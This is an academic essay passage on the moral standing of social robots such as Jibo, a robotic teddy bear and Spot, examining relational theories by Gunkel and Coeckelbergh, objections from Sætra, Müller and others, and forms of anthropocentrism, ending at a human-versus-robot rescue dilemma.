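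Abootaleb Safdari (2025), who outlines a relational theory of his own, calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks slipping back into the properties approach it was meant to avoid. The risk is visible in Coeckelbergh's early phrase about properties as they appear to us. A theorist who replaces "Jibo is happy" with "Jibo appears happy" is still looking for a feature of Jibo that will justify how people treat it.

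### Reading properties in afterwards

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give all three critics the same answer, that a relational approach keeps properties but changes their function. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, they call morally significant properties "retroactively (presup)posited", meaning that people supply the property afterwards and then treat it as though it had been their reason all along. For example, if a visitor asked White's children why they say goodnight to a robot, they might answer that the robot likes them, but the habit may have started before they believed that.

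How often this happens is partly a question for psychologists. Jonathan Gratch, who studies how people interact with virtual humans, told WHYY that the way we treat a person, dog or machine depends on "what kind of mind we think it has". On this account, the belief about a mind comes before the treatment, as Sætra's argument requires. But the influence could easily run both ways. A child who plays with Jibo might come to think that it likes her and then play with it more. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim only that their reversal is "just as likely" as the usual order, though they add that it may be more honest.

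Their reply answers the charge of disguise, but it would be stronger if it distinguished what causes a relationship from what justifies moral standing. Sætra shows that a robot's features *cause* people to relate to it, while the properties approach says that certain features *justify* treating a being well. Nobody thinks that a motor that lets a robot lean forward justifies anything. One can accept that the motor helped to produce the relationship without treating it as a ground of moral standing. Similarly, two people may become friends because they sat next to each other at school, but that is not why they owe each other loyalty.

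But Breazeal's team built the motor and the purr into Jibo before any family had met it, so these are not properties that people read into it afterwards. The reversal therefore applies to the mind that owners attribute to Jibo, but not to the design that led them to attribute one, which the manufacturer controls.

Nyholm's objection also still applies. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that we are obliged to respond to something before we know anything about what it is. Even if that is true, leaving Jibo in White's home office and moving it to the guest bedroom are both responses. To explain why the move would be wrong for a dog but harmless for Jibo, they need some difference between Jibo and a dog. They could point to the different relationships that families have with dogs and robots, but White herself compared her Jibo to a dog.

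They also appeal to Kant, who held that we never have access to a thing as it is in itself. White does know her robot only as it appears to her, but she knows her children in the same way, so Kant's point cannot help her decide whether Jibo enjoyed their time together. Kant also distinguished appearance from illusion. A stick standing in water looks bent, and we can find out that it is straight without knowing the stick as it is in itself. We can investigate a robot's apparent pleasure too, and this is easier with Jibo than with a lobster, because people wrote Jibo's software and can explain what produces the purr.

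### Whether Jibo has a face

For Levinas, the other person always exceeds my idea of them. Wohl applied "the face of the other" to how non-experts meet robots, and explored an ethics based on the user seeing the robot as infinitely complex. Jibo is hard to see that way. The Quartz reviewer, who had wanted a robot friend since childhood, found within a week that its sociability was limited to call and response, yet still sympathised with it. A defender of Gunkel can say that this sympathy is what matters, and that it did not depend on the robot seeming mysterious.

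*Should Robots Have Standing?*, a 2022 editorial by Gunkel, Coeckelbergh and Anne Gerdes, describes a similar argument by a writer named Quick. Quick finds that people who empathise with social robots experience this as an ethical encounter, and concludes that such robots are due minimal moral consideration. The finding seems right about at least some of Jibo's owners, but the conclusion needs a further premise, that an encounter people experience as ethical gives them an obligation to the thing they meet. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has long studied people's attachments to machines, would reject that premise. She told WHYY that "the performance of empathy is not empathy", and she worries that design cues trick people into thinking that a robot returns their feelings.

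Jibo's scripted lines don't by themselves show that it has no face, since people also say goodbye in borrowed words, at funerals and in greetings cards. But a mourner who reads out a prayer can mean it, or can stop halfway through and refuse to go on. Levinas thought that the face resists me by forbidding what I am still physically able to do. Jibo twerked "begrudgingly" when the Quartz reviewer made it perform for colleagues, but the company had written that reluctance as entertainment and could as easily have written eager consent. If scripted reluctance is enough for a face, a manufacturer can decide how strongly its robots plead with people.

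## Coeckelbergh's robotic teddy bear and indirect standing

In 2021, Coeckelbergh argued that people sometimes have good reason to protect a robot for the sake of the humans around it, even if the robot has no claim of its own. His argument does not depend on whether the robot really confronts anyone, which is hard to say when a company has scripted its reluctance. One of his examples is "Teddy Bear 2.0", an intelligent toy that helps create the illusion of a living companion, whereas a child with an ordinary stuffed bear has to do all the pretending.

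Coeckelbergh was partly filling a gap in his own theory. The relational approach can explain how a child comes to treat a bear as a kind of person, because people talk to it and about it as one. But he admitted that caring about a bear does not seem to justify giving it moral standing, and that it was unclear what his approach meant in practice. He went back to Kant's remarks on animals for help.

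### The man who has his dog shot

Kant thought that a man who has his old working dog shot wrongs humanity, not the dog, because he damages his own kindness. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that cruelty dulls a person's shared feeling of an animal's suffering, a feeling people need in their dealings with one another.

Coeckelbergh thinks anyone who accepts this indirect argument for dogs must also accept it for robots, since Kant's argument doesn't depend on the dog having moral standing of its own.

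The argument carries over to robots only if people react to them somewhat as they react to animals. Kant's dog has no claim on its owner, but it does suffer, and cruelty dulls the owner's response to that suffering. A man who breaks a toy he knows to be unfeeling may have no such response to dull. There is some evidence that people do react to robots in this way. Kate Darling found that people hesitated to smash a robot after hearing a story that personalised it, and Suzuki and colleagues found that people empathise with robots, though less than with humans.

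### Four conditions

Coeckelbergh set out four conditions, concerning character, attachment, shared activity and doubt. A robot that meets any one of them has some indirect standing, and there may be other ways to gain it.

The condition about character modifies Kant's argument. A robot has indirect standing if other people would see someone who harmed it as a bad person or a danger to humans. Coeckelbergh asks whether we would trust someone who tortures an octopus in the same room as our child, and the same question can be asked about a man who burns a humanoid robot with a soldering iron. Because the test concerns character, nobody has to prove that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, which Coeckelbergh concedes is hard to prove for digital technology. But the test also depends on what onlookers think. Kant thought the cruel man damaged himself whatever his neighbours thought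 of him, whereas on Coeckelbergh's version part of the reason to stop him disappears if they find the cruelty funny.

A robot also has indirect standing if someone has become attached to it. Here the human matters as a moral patient. If a care robot comforts someone in hospital, a visitor should not hit it, because the visitor ought to respect that person's feelings about the robot. The robot need not feel anything in return.

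Shared play or work can also give a robot indirect standing. A blind person needs her guide dog, so someone who injures the dog harms her too, whatever the dog's own moral standing. The same applies to a robot that an elderly man needs to help him out of his chair, or that a child enjoys playing with. Coeckelbergh requires the activity to be ethically good, so helping burglars would not give a robot such standing.

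Finally, a robot has indirect standing if its user seriously doubts whether it has moral standing. Coeckelbergh imagines someone dealing with an agent over the internet without knowing whether it is a person or a program. That user should not press a button that would destroy the agent. People have made terrible mistakes about the standing of other humans and animals, and he thinks dog owners in Kant's day would have done better to act on whatever doubts they had.

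### One child's bear

Suppose a six-year-old girl has a robotic bear that calls her by name, plays a counting game with her and whimpers when anyone holds it upside down. Her older brother likes to make it whimper, and he decides to drop it down the stairs.

The bear meets all four conditions. The parents would think worse of the boy if he enjoyed the whimpering, and might watch him more closely around the cat. His sister loves the bear, dropping it would end the counting game, and she has asked whether the fall would hurt it. Coeckelbergh suggests that one user's doubt is enough to give a robot some standing, though others may always question that standing, and that widespread agreement would give it more. Her parents can open the bear and show her that the whimper comes from a tilt sensor. If she believes them, her doubt disappears, but the bear still meets the other three conditions.

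Those three reasons all concern humans. If the boy does break the bear, the children's father might replace it overnight with an identical one that has downloaded the same memories. If the girl never finds out, her attachment and her game continue, and the worst her father has done is deceive her. Her attachment and her game give no one a reason to regret what happened to the first bear. That seems right for a toy, but few people would accept the same conclusion about a dog.

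An ordinary stuffed bear could meet the same conditions, but Coeckelbergh thinks a robot will usually meet them more fully because it invites more empathy and raises more doubt. A robot's technical properties matter by helping to produce people's responses. He can therefore accept Sætra's claim that a robot's design helps to cause the relationship without weakening his own argument. A company can still raise the robotic bear's standing by programming a more pitiful whimper, but this mostly creates a duty among family members to consider one another's feelings.

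Doubt gives the girl a different kind of reason to spare the bear. If she spares it in case it can feel, she does so for its own sake, and if she wrongly drops it, the bear is the one harmed. Coeckelbergh calls this argument indirect because it starts from a human's doubt. But the doubt is about whether the bear has direct standing, and the precaution makes sense only if she could be wrong about that.

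The appeal to doubt also needs a limit. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, points out that nobody can be absolutely certain that trees lack sentience, but denies that we should therefore treat them as sentient. Coeckelbergh lists "serious doubt" as a condition, although he later writes as if any doubt would be enough. Requiring serious doubt is easier to defend. But to tell serious doubt from idle doubt, the parents have to look at how the bear behaves and what is inside it, just as someone who based moral standing on properties would.

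### Bears that nobody owns

If the girl puts the bear in a cupboard at twelve and forgets it, it loses most of its standing on Coeckelbergh's account, although the bear itself has not changed. An identical bear in a shop never had much standing. Critics have long complained that relational theories favour whoever happens to be near us, and two of Coeckelbergh's conditions, attachment and shared play, seem to have this effect.

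Coeckelbergh's answer is moral imagination, which he takes from Fesmire's work on the American pragmatist John Dewey. People can picture situations distant in time or place, so he suggests rewording the conditions so that we should give a being indirect standing if we can *imagine* having a relationship with it or feeling empathy for it. He says this could extend moral concern to the entire planet and beyond.

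Appealing to imagination helps with the stranger who has never met the girl, since he can imagine what the bear means to her. But imagining a relationship is far too broad as a sufficient condition for standing. People can imagine a relationship with almost anything, as they do when watching animated films about lamps and toy soldiers, so every bear in the shop would have standing. It seems better to use imagination only to notice relationships that other people have or are likely to have. The bear in the shop would then have very little standing, which is probably what most people already think.

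### How much standing

Coeckelbergh holds that the more fully a robot meets the conditions, the higher its indirect standing. If people hardly relate to it and are almost sure that it does not matter, its standing is low. He also assumes that indirect standing is always lower than direct standing, because direct standing concerns the worth of the being itself. So the girl ranks above her bear however much she loves it, which seems to offer the start of a rule for choosing whom to rescue.

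But he is uneasy about asking "how much" a being counts. He says the question already distances us from the being, and that even ascribing standing to it places humans above it. He therefore offers the conditions as working criteria for people to discuss and try out, in keeping with the pragmatist view that an ethical idea has to be shown to work in practice.

Coeckelbergh's worry is understandable, because a father who works out how much the bear in the road counts before picking it up no longer sees it as his daughter does. But people mostly ask how much something counts when they cannot protect everything, and if they refuse to ask, they will choose by habit or by what is nearest. Levinas accepted that people must compare once a third party arrives. Coeckelbergh offers a rough standard for comparing, which Levinas did not, but then warns against relying on it and does not say when to set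 that warning aside.

### The standing of the humans

The boy should leave the bear alone mainly because his sister counts morally. If she didn't, neither her attachment nor her game would give the bear any standing. Coeckelbergh acknowledges this. All four arguments assume that humans have direct standing as feeling, playing and doubting beings. He had raised a similar difficulty in *Robot rights?* (2010), where he objected that both direct and indirect arguments rest on claims about what an entity is. The 2021 argument avoids such claims about robots but still relies on claims about what humans are.

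Coeckelbergh also questions human standing. He says the view that humans have high direct standing is historical, and that people produced it partly through language. He thinks it inconsistent to doubt the standing of every other being while refusing to doubt our own. Yet he writes that he personally believes we should always treat human beings well because they are human, though he has doubts about how to justify this belief. He also writes that he does not see how robots could have direct standing.

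He has a practical reason for raising those doubts. An authoritarian regime might persuade its citizens that a certain group is less than human. A citizen who meets a member of the group may still feel that she owes this person something. Telling her that all humans have direct standing may not work, because the regime has taught her that this person is an exception. But the condition about doubt applies to humans too, so under it she should give the person the benefit of the doubt. Coeckelbergh wants indirect arguments as a second line of defence for people whose direct standing others have stopped recognising.

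That is a good reason to have such arguments, but questioning human standing also threatens the argument about the bear, which depends on the girl having moral standing. Coeckelbergh has two replies.

According to Coeckelbergh, the argument does not need humans to have absolute moral standing. A working view of humans as social, feeling and doubting beings may be enough, and their so-called direct standing may itself be relational. He says this may collapse the distinction between direct and indirect standing, but thinks the idea is worth developing.

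If so, human priority seems insecure. The girl ranked above the bear because her standing was direct and the bear's was not. Without that distinction, both have standing through relations and can differ only in degree. She would still come first in almost any family. But an old man with no friends or relatives, whom nobody needs for anything, would rank below the bear on attachment and shared activity. Coeckelbergh could reply that people today widely and strongly agree that every human counts, but then the old man's priority would last only as long as that agreement.

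Relations between humans may also be a less stable basis for moral standing than they seem. *Dangerous liaisons* discusses philosophers who hold that human moral status comes from the practices through which people learn to respect one another, and argues that social AI poses a problem for this view as well as for views based on human traits. Robotic bears could create such a problem. Children who learn affection partly from toys designed never to seem bored with them might come to expect the same of people, which would change the practices that are supposed to support human standing.

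Coeckelbergh also replies that indirect standing comes in addition to direct standing. In these arguments he takes no position on who has direct standing, so they don't reduce anyone's. The girl keeps whatever direct standing she has and gains indirect standing from her parents' love.

Coeckelbergh's reply preserves human priority if the bear has no direct standing and no amount of indirect standing can outweigh direct standing. He assumes the second condition with only a short explanation. But the reply preserves human priority by keeping the traditional view of humans, including the part he had just criticised. He also does not say who comes first if some future robot turns out to have direct standing.

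### Pencils

Müller accuses the relational turn of relativism and reduces it to a short argument. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status. I feel responsibility towards my pencils. Therefore my pencils have moral status. He thinks this conclusion is close to absurd, even if a whole society worships pencils or I endorse my feelings after careful thought. Nobody would conclude that red-haired women lack moral status just because some society thinks so. He adds that a relativist cannot criticise someone who replies that, for him, robots have no moral status.

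Müller nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil or his teddy bear. In his view, such things deserve consideration because he has moral status and cares about them. He calls this "derived moral status" and suggests that Coeckelbergh had recently moved towards the same idea. He also thinks that a person who steps on his own teddy bear shows a lack of self-respect, which resembles the condition about character.

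The two philosophers nearly agree about the bear. The pencil argument does not undermine Coeckelbergh's conditions about character, attachment and shared activity, because none of them makes the bear a moral patient in its own right. It is a much stronger objection to the suggestion that human standing is relational too, because if standing depends on how people feel and what they agree on, a society that denies standing to red-haired women has made no mistake.

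Coeckelbergh sympathises with the worry but denies that anything goes, because moral experience constrains us. People have found by living together that some arrangements are bad for them and their societies, and they have learned to treat at least some animals better. He also replies that appeals to absolute standards have varied just as much. Kant believed he was following reason when he denied that the dog had any claim, and most people now think he was wrong.

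The point about Kant is a good reason for modesty, but a relativist cannot easily use the words "learned" and "wrong". If people have learned something about dogs since Kant's time, the older view missed something. A pragmatist can avoid eternal truths by saying that the newer view solves problems better, but must then say whose problems count. Coeckelbergh mentions what is good "for people and their societies". Experience can constrain morality in this way only if people already matter, so his answer to relativism assumes part of the human standing that he had questioned.

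Gunkel and Coeckelbergh later adopted a more favourable view of relativism from Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that relativism describes circumstances in which people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also adopted Charles Ess's "ethical pluralism", a middle position which holds that different cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently. For example, two cultures might both value loyalty to old companions but disagree about whether a robot can be one.

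Kęstutis Mosakas had already objected that Gunkel never explains how pluralism fits with a thoroughly relational ethics. A pluralist who is not a relativist needs at least one criterion that holds everywhere, for example that people should value life, even if cultures disagree about what counts as life. This seems correct, and Ess's definition includes shared norms. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would need to say which norms those are, and whether anything besides being shared gives them authority.

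Critics of relational accounts offer fixed criteria. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) argues for judging a robot by qualities such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. The girl's bear would fail that test and keep only its derived status. But a strict version of the test, like strict tests based on other properties, would also exclude babies.

### Declaring that something counts

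In 2023, Coeckelbergh offered a further reply, a performative view of moral status. J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. For example, a couple get married by saying their vows in the right setting. John Searle argued that people create much of social reality in this way, by collectively treating one thing as another, such as paper as money. Judith Butler added, in her work on gender, that such realities last only if people keep performing them. Coeckelbergh applied these ideas to moral status. In his view, people declared that every human has certain rights, and they have to repeat that declaration, in words and actions, whenever someone violates those rights.

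Coeckelbergh took an example from a dispute on Twitter, where Joanna Bryson had criticised him and a co-author for writing about the "citizenship" of Sophia, a humanoid robot, instead of her "honorary citizenship". He asked why the discussion became so heated if it was only about facts, and concluded that both sides were trying to change how people talk about robots. He was probably right, but the heated discussion is weak evidence for his conclusion, because people also quarrel fiercely about facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

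This view underlies the reply that a status people establish together becomes a stable social fact, like a currency. Coeckelbergh accepts that this is a form of cultural relativism, but he denies that each person can decide moral status individually. He adds that a declaration has to make sense to its audience, and that if someone claimed today that some humans have no moral status, most people would ignore the claim.

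One critic used Searle's own theory against this view. A declaration normally works because the speaker holds a recognised position, as a registrar does at a wedding, and nobody holds such a position for moral status. Without one, a declaration is only a proposal that succeeds if others accept it, and they usually want reasons. If the girl announces at dinner that her bear counts, her family will ask why, and she will probably say that it gets scared. Coeckelbergh cites Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* as an example of words that changed the standing of animals, but Singer persuaded readers with an argument about suffering. The critic also pointed out that two communities that had merely made opposite declarations about robots would have nothing to discuss. This objection seems right about how moral argument works, though Coeckelbergh could accept it and still say that the way people talk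 affects which reasons they find convincing.

Müller's example of one person who loves pencils does not undermine an account in which moral status depends on collective agreement. His example of the citizen under an authoritarian regime is harder to answer. Her government has persuaded most people that a minority is less than human, and its officials repeat this claim daily to an audience that finds it sensible. On Coeckelbergh's account, the minority's low status is now a social fact, and the stability that was supposed to protect people helps to preserve that low status.

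Whether the citizen can still object depends on which version of the view Coeckelbergh holds. The weak version describes only how people construct moral status in practice, so a society could still be wrong about it. On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of such social facts. Coeckelbergh presents both but doubts that the weak one is stable, since someone who says that all humans really have rights is also doing something with words. But a witness who tells a court what she saw is doing something with words too, and her testimony can still be true or false. The weak version therefore seems easier to defend than he allows, and it lets the citizen say that the regime is wrong about her neighbour.

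## The kicked robot dog and two kinds of anthropocentrism

In 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which designers kicked Spot, their four-legged robot, to show that it could regain its balance. Unlike the girl with her bear, most viewers had never touched the robot, but some felt sorry for it anyway. One wrote "Poor Spot!", and another said that kicking even a robot dog "just seems wrong". People reacted similarly when vandals in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off HitchBOT, a robot that had been hitchhiking across the country.

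In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) looked for a justification for these reactions and found little help in the standard theories. Moral rules have traditionally concerned humans, so none forbids kicking a robot, and anyone who judges acts by their consequences will point out that Spot feels no pain. Virtue ethics did better, because habitually abusing robots may give a person a bad character even if he never hurts a human. But Coeckelbergh complained that this argument is about the person who kicks, "regardless of what happens to the robot".

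He wanted an answer that considered Spot itself, and returned to his view that moral standing arises from how people and robots relate. He did not conclude that the kick was wrong, but he recommended caution and suggested that people might first respond to apparent suffering in case it is real.

Coeckelbergh's answer, however, also depends on human experience and language, so it may be no less human-centred than the one he rejected. He seems to have addressed this on 2 June 2021 in a keynote called "Is it acceptable to kick a robot dog?" at "Rabbits and Robots", a workshop on the rights of animals and artificial intelligences. According to Mamak, Coeckelbergh suggested there that the relational approach is anthropocentric epistemically, but not necessarily morally.

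The source for the remark is Mamak's report, which he published five weeks later. The organiser's programme, on the Cambridge Centre for Animal Rights Law's *Workshops* page, lists only speakers, titles and times. But Coeckelbergh's own writing supports the first half of the remark. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, he wrote that "Humans are the subject of moral status ascription", meaning that humans do the ascribing. The same paper gives some support to the second half, since he departs from Levinas by allowing for moral relations with animals and robots. That rules out the view that only humans count, but not the view that humans count for more.

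### What each kind claims

Epistemic anthropocentrism is the claim that humans can judge moral standing only from human experience, language and concepts. Moral anthropocentrism is the claim that only humans count morally, or that they count for more than anything else. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), Battaglia starts from the stricter version, in which the interests of other beings matter only if they affect humans. In the looser version, someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, but the dog counts for less than a person.

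The epistemic claim does not imply the moral one. A vet can assess a horse's pain only with human senses and concepts, but she may still conclude that it matters as much as the same pain in a person. The moral claim does not imply the epistemic one either. Sætra describes an old religious picture in which everything on earth exists to serve something higher, with water serving plants, plants serving animals, and animals serving humans. A believer who thinks God revealed this order puts humans above animals based on what she takes to be more than human knowledge.

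All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Humans come first morally | Humans do not come first morally |
|---|---|---|
| **People can judge only from a human standpoint** | A contractualist who thinks that people made morality by agreement, for their own benefit | A relationalist who has come to see some animals or robots as the equals of humans |
| **People can reach a standpoint that is not merely human** | A believer who thinks that God placed humans above the animals and revealed this | A utilitarian who thinks that reason can take an impartial view, from which equal suffering counts equally |

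Coeckelbergh's reported remark puts the relational approach in the top row of the table but doesn't settle which column it belongs in, because a relationalist may put humans first but doesn't have to. Levinas's claim that the human face has priority is hard to place for the same reason.

Willert and Knudsen, in *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, also warn against confusing the question of whether humans have abilities that other beings lack with the question of whether humans have a special moral status. Typical humans can do basic trigonometry and typical dogs cannot, but one cannot infer from this whether it is wrong to kick a dog. Coeckelbergh thinks that Western culture has often defined humans by contrast with gods, animals or machines, and that humanoid robots now serve this purpose because they are similar enough to humans to need distinguishing from them. Even if people correctly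 identify how humans differ from robots, they still have to show that the difference matters morally.

Willert and Knudsen also distinguish moral agents, whom others can praise or blame, from moral patients. One can consistently hold that only humans are agents but that every sentient animal is a patient. In their view, some human-centredness about agency is unavoidable, because a demand to stop mistreating animals can only be addressed to humans. Similarly, the viewer who demanded "stop kicking those poor robots" was addressing Boston Dynamics, not Spot.

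### The charges from Sætra and Barrow

Sætra borrows two other terms from environmental ethics. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that humans matter morally and that most other things matter little or not at all. Axiological anthropocentrism is the view that value comes from humans, who assign it according to what they care about and need. A person who accepts only the axiological kind may want to protect many animals, rivers and robots, provided that people value them. Sætra argues that relationalists have moved from the ethical kind to the axiological kind and mistaken this for abandoning anthropocentrism. He calls the result "neo-anthropocentrism".

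Sætra's main evidence is that the relations are one-sided. Relational theories in animal ethics usually require some mutuality, as when a dog and its owner respond to each other. In robot ethics, Sætra writes, "What occurs in the other entity is seemingly irrelevant." The relation between Spot and the viewers who pitied it existed only on the viewers' side. Sætra also applies one of Gunkel's objections to Gunkel's own account. Gunkel had called Kate Darling's case for protecting robots anthropocentric because it depends on how "we" see things, but his account also makes a robot's standing depend on how people perceive and treat it.

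Barrow makes a similar charge. Gunkel objected to older theories of personhood because they made humans "judge and jury", who both set the criteria and decided who met them. Barrow replies that even if a relationist drops the criteria, humans still judge each case. Humans also have some control over the evidence, because a person decides whether to bring a robot into the house and so what kind of relationship they will have with it. He concludes that Gunkel's account gives humans preferential treatment.

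That conclusion does not follow, because having a human judge doesn't guarantee a verdict in favour of humans. Human juries, for example, sometimes convict people of cruelty to animals. The distinction between epistemic and moral anthropocentrism therefore answers the charge of preferential treatment. It is less helpful against the charge that Gunkel is inconsistent, because he had objected to humans being the judges at all, whatever they decided. That charge has less force against Coeckelbergh, who accepts that humans do the judging. Both still face a practical worry. Courts replace a judge who is related to one of the parties, even if the judge might have been fair, but nobody can replace humans as the judges of whether robots have moral standing.

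The distinction answers even less of Sætra's charge, which is that on the relationalists' account human perceptions and responses *produce* moral standing. He agrees that relationalism gets past human chauvinism, so he is not accusing anyone of moral anthropocentrism in the sense used here. He also doesn't think anthropocentrism is always bad, and he suggests that relationalists might call their view "weak anthropocentrism" and defend it under that name.

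"Epistemic" is the wrong word for Coeckelbergh's anthropocentrism, because he makes moral standing itself depend on humans. Astronomers can study stars only with human eyes and instruments, but the stars do not depend on astronomers. Coeckelbergh observes that humans ascribe moral standing and infers that a thing's status "is not independent from human subjectivity". The observation is about who makes the judgement, whereas the conclusion is about what the status depends on. If relations constitute standing, and the relations that matter are always with humans, then humans are the source of standing as well as its judges.

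### Value that comes from humans but is not for them

Environmental philosophers had already faced this problem. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued that even if nothing would have value without someone to value it, a forest can matter for more than what people get out of it. He distinguished anthropogenic value, which originates in human valuing, from anthropocentric value, which serves human interests. For example, a woman may want blue whales to survive even though she doesn't expect to see one or gain anything from them. In Callicott's view, the whales' value comes from people like her, but she values them for their own sake.

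Sætra's description of axiological anthropocentrism, "For us, by us", treats the two kinds as one, but Callicott's distinction shows that something can be by us without being for us. Relationalists are committed only to "by us". The viewer who wrote "Poor Spot!" had a human reaction, but it was about what was happening to Spot. The same distinction separates Coeckelbergh's answer to the kicking from the one he found in virtue ethics. Both start from humans, but the virtue ethicist's reason for leaving Spot alone is also about humans, since it concerns the character of the person who kicks.

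"Anthropogenic" therefore describes the relational approach better than either word in the reported remark. The position is respectable, and many people think humans confer all value. Its drawback is that moral standing may be missing wherever there are no humans to confer it.

### Robots without people

Suppose that machines on the far side of the Moon build a robot that no human has met or heard of. Suppose also that it can really feel pain, and that a fault has left it in agony.

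Barrow takes relationism to make a being's moral status depend on its having a relationship with a human. On that reading, the lunar robot has no status. Callicott's view handles the case better, because people can value things they have never encountered, and someone on Earth may already care about any creature in pain, wherever it is. A theory based on encounters cannot give that answer as easily. Coeckelbergh could instead appeal to the form of life, because people already have ways of talking about machines and about pain, and these cover robots that nobody has met. But he also thinks that robots are treated as things in the present form of life, so the lunar robot would not gain status until the culture changed.

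A relationalist might say that the robot counts morally because people *would* respond to it if they met it. This raises Sætra's problem about robots still in the shop again, since whatever would make people respond is a feature the robot already has.

*The Moral Standing of Machines* begins to develop another answer. Coeckelbergh writes that determining a robot's standing would require knowing its relations "with other machines and with humans", much as an animal has a place in an ecosystem. The lunar robot does have relations with the machines that built it. But Coeckelbergh soon turns to the relation between the human who judges and the thing judged. Machines also build most car parts, so it is unclear why having been built by machines should give anything a moral claim.

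If an astronaut finds the robot, she will probably say that it had been in pain all along and that this was bad before she arrived. An anthropogenic account can allow this, because she is applying her present attitudes to the past, as people do when they condemn cruelty that nobody objected to at the time. This seems to be the relationalist's best reply. But the astronaut's judgment then rests almost entirely on the robot's pain, and the encounter is only how she learned of it.

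Suppose that humanity dies out and robots carry on, repairing one another and keeping the power stations running. If their standing existed only because humans conferred it, it seems to end with the last human, although nothing about the robots has changed. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley argued against the view that only human interests matter by imagining a last man who destroys every living thing he can before he dies. One can likewise ask whether a last woman would do wrong by setting a timer to blow up the robots after her death.

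On an anthropogenic account, people can still condemn her, because people alive now can care about what happens after everyone has gone, just as a man of eighty can care about the oak he is planting. The judgement is anthropogenic because humans make it, even though it concerns a time without them.

Such an account has more difficulty explaining how the surviving robots could wrong one another. A relationalist might answer that by then the robots would confer standing on each other by responding to each other and sharing a language. Standing would depend on relations between subjects, and humans would merely have been the first. That would remove humans from the centre, but the relationalist would have to explain how a robot that responds differs from a thermostat that switches on a boiler. The obvious answer is that the robot has some capacity of its own, such as feeling or understanding.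 If the robots have no such capacity, it is hard to see how anyone loses anything when their standing disappears.

### Puzio's shared house

Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, rejects the picture of a human on one side and a robot on the other. She calls Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's theory only modestly relational. In her view, it treats a relationship as an interaction between separate individuals, and the properties people project onto robots are still modelled on human ones. She calls her alternative "eco-relational", from the Greek word for a house. Humans, animals and robots all live in the house, whereas the word "environment" suggests a human in the middle with everything else around them.

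Puzio argues that abilities are things beings do, with particular bodies in particular surroundings. Many birds use mental maps to find their feeding places again, and it would make no sense to call a dolphin unintelligent because it cannot operate a computer. Humans do not exercise their abilities alone. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon guides a robot that makes very precise operations possible, and each has to adjust to the other. Puzio calls this a "co-action" because the result is more than the sum of what the two would do separately.

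Puzio's proposal partly answers Sætra's complaint about one-sidedness, since the surgeon and the robot affect each other, whereas nothing in Spot changed when strangers felt sorry for it. It also makes human recognition less important, because the robot shapes the operation whether or not anyone in the theatre has feelings about it. But something can shape what people do without having any claim on them. Puzio mentions that glasses and hearing aids also transform perception, yet someone who breaks a pair of glasses does not wrong the glasses. Her examples show that people depend on machines more deeply than they tend to notice, which is not enough to make machines moral patients.

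She admits that ethics cannot rest on relationships alone, because how we should treat something cannot depend only on someone's subjective relationship with it. She points to dignity, a concept meant to protect every human life however others perceive it. She also asks how law and politics would work if the line between human and non-human blurred, and she leaves open how to apply her approach in practice. A surgeon who could save either the patient or the robot could not use the idea of co-action to choose between them, and would presumably fall back on dignity.

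Gunkel and Coeckelbergh made a bolder claim in 2025: "Humans need not be the moral reference point." They argue that if standing emerges from relationships, and not from qualities beings already have, people can question the assumption that humans are supreme. They want "mutual recognition" to replace domination by one side.

The claim is plausible if a reference point is a standard of comparison. A robot would not need to resemble a human to count morally, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had complained that Singer and Regan required such resemblance of animals. If a reference point is the source of moral standing, the rest of their chapter is evidence against the claim. They write that moral status depends on how the other stands "in relationship to us", and that the standing of robots should follow from the roles they play in human society. Spot is also probably incapable of mutual recognition.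 They reply at some length to Sætra's objection about properties but not to his objection about anthropocentrism, although Callicott's distinction would have given them a reasonable answer to it.

### What follows for a rescuer

Moral anthropocentrism has the clearest consequences for whom to save. On the strict version, the rescuer always saves the person, and the robot matters only if losing it would affect somebody. On the looser version, the robot may have a claim of its own, but the person's claim is stronger. This settles a choice between one human and one robot, but not between one human and fifty robots unless human priority is absolute, which the looser version does not require.

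Epistemic anthropocentrism does not settle even the choice between one human and one robot. In 2016, a worker at the Cincinnati Zoo killed a gorilla to protect a three-year-old who had fallen into its enclosure. According to Mamak, environmental ethicists were not certain that this was right. They were judging from a human standpoint, but they did not take the child's priority for granted. The epistemic claim does give a rescuer a reason to distrust her first impression. She can read fear in a human face far more easily than in a machine, and she may mistake that for a difference in how much they matter. She could also make the opposite mistake if the robot's designers have given it a sweeter face than the old man beside it has.

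The claim that standing is anthropogenic also doesn't settle whether humans or robots come first. The source of a value need not be its main beneficiary, although some people infer that humans must come first because the relations start with them. Parents, for example, often value their child's life above their own. People could in principle give a robot a standing as high as a human's, but they would need a reason to do so or to refuse. Coeckelbergh's reported remark gives no reason for either, and Mamak concluded that even with this clarification it was "still unclear" whether anyone may sacrifice a human to save a robot.

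## Choosing between a human and a robot in a fire

A fire starts in a block of flats. A widow on the second floor gets out, but her companion robot is still inside. She has lived with it for six years, plays cards with it and has told it most of her stories about her late husband. A man who came to view an empty room has passed out in the smoke on the landing outside her door. Nobody in the building knows his name. A firefighter has time to carry either the man or the robot down the stairs, but not both.

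The robot stores its memories only in its body, so the fire would destroy it for good. Mamak makes the same assumption when he compares theories of moral standing.

Most people would want the firefighter to save the man. Jonathan Herring, a law professor at Oxford, begins *The Value of Relationships* with a similar fire, in which someone can save either a stranger or a cat. He says that choosing "is the easy bit" and that explaining the choice is harder. A theory of moral standing can therefore fail by giving the firefighter the wrong answer, a bad reason for the right answer, or no answer.

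### What the theories tell the firefighter

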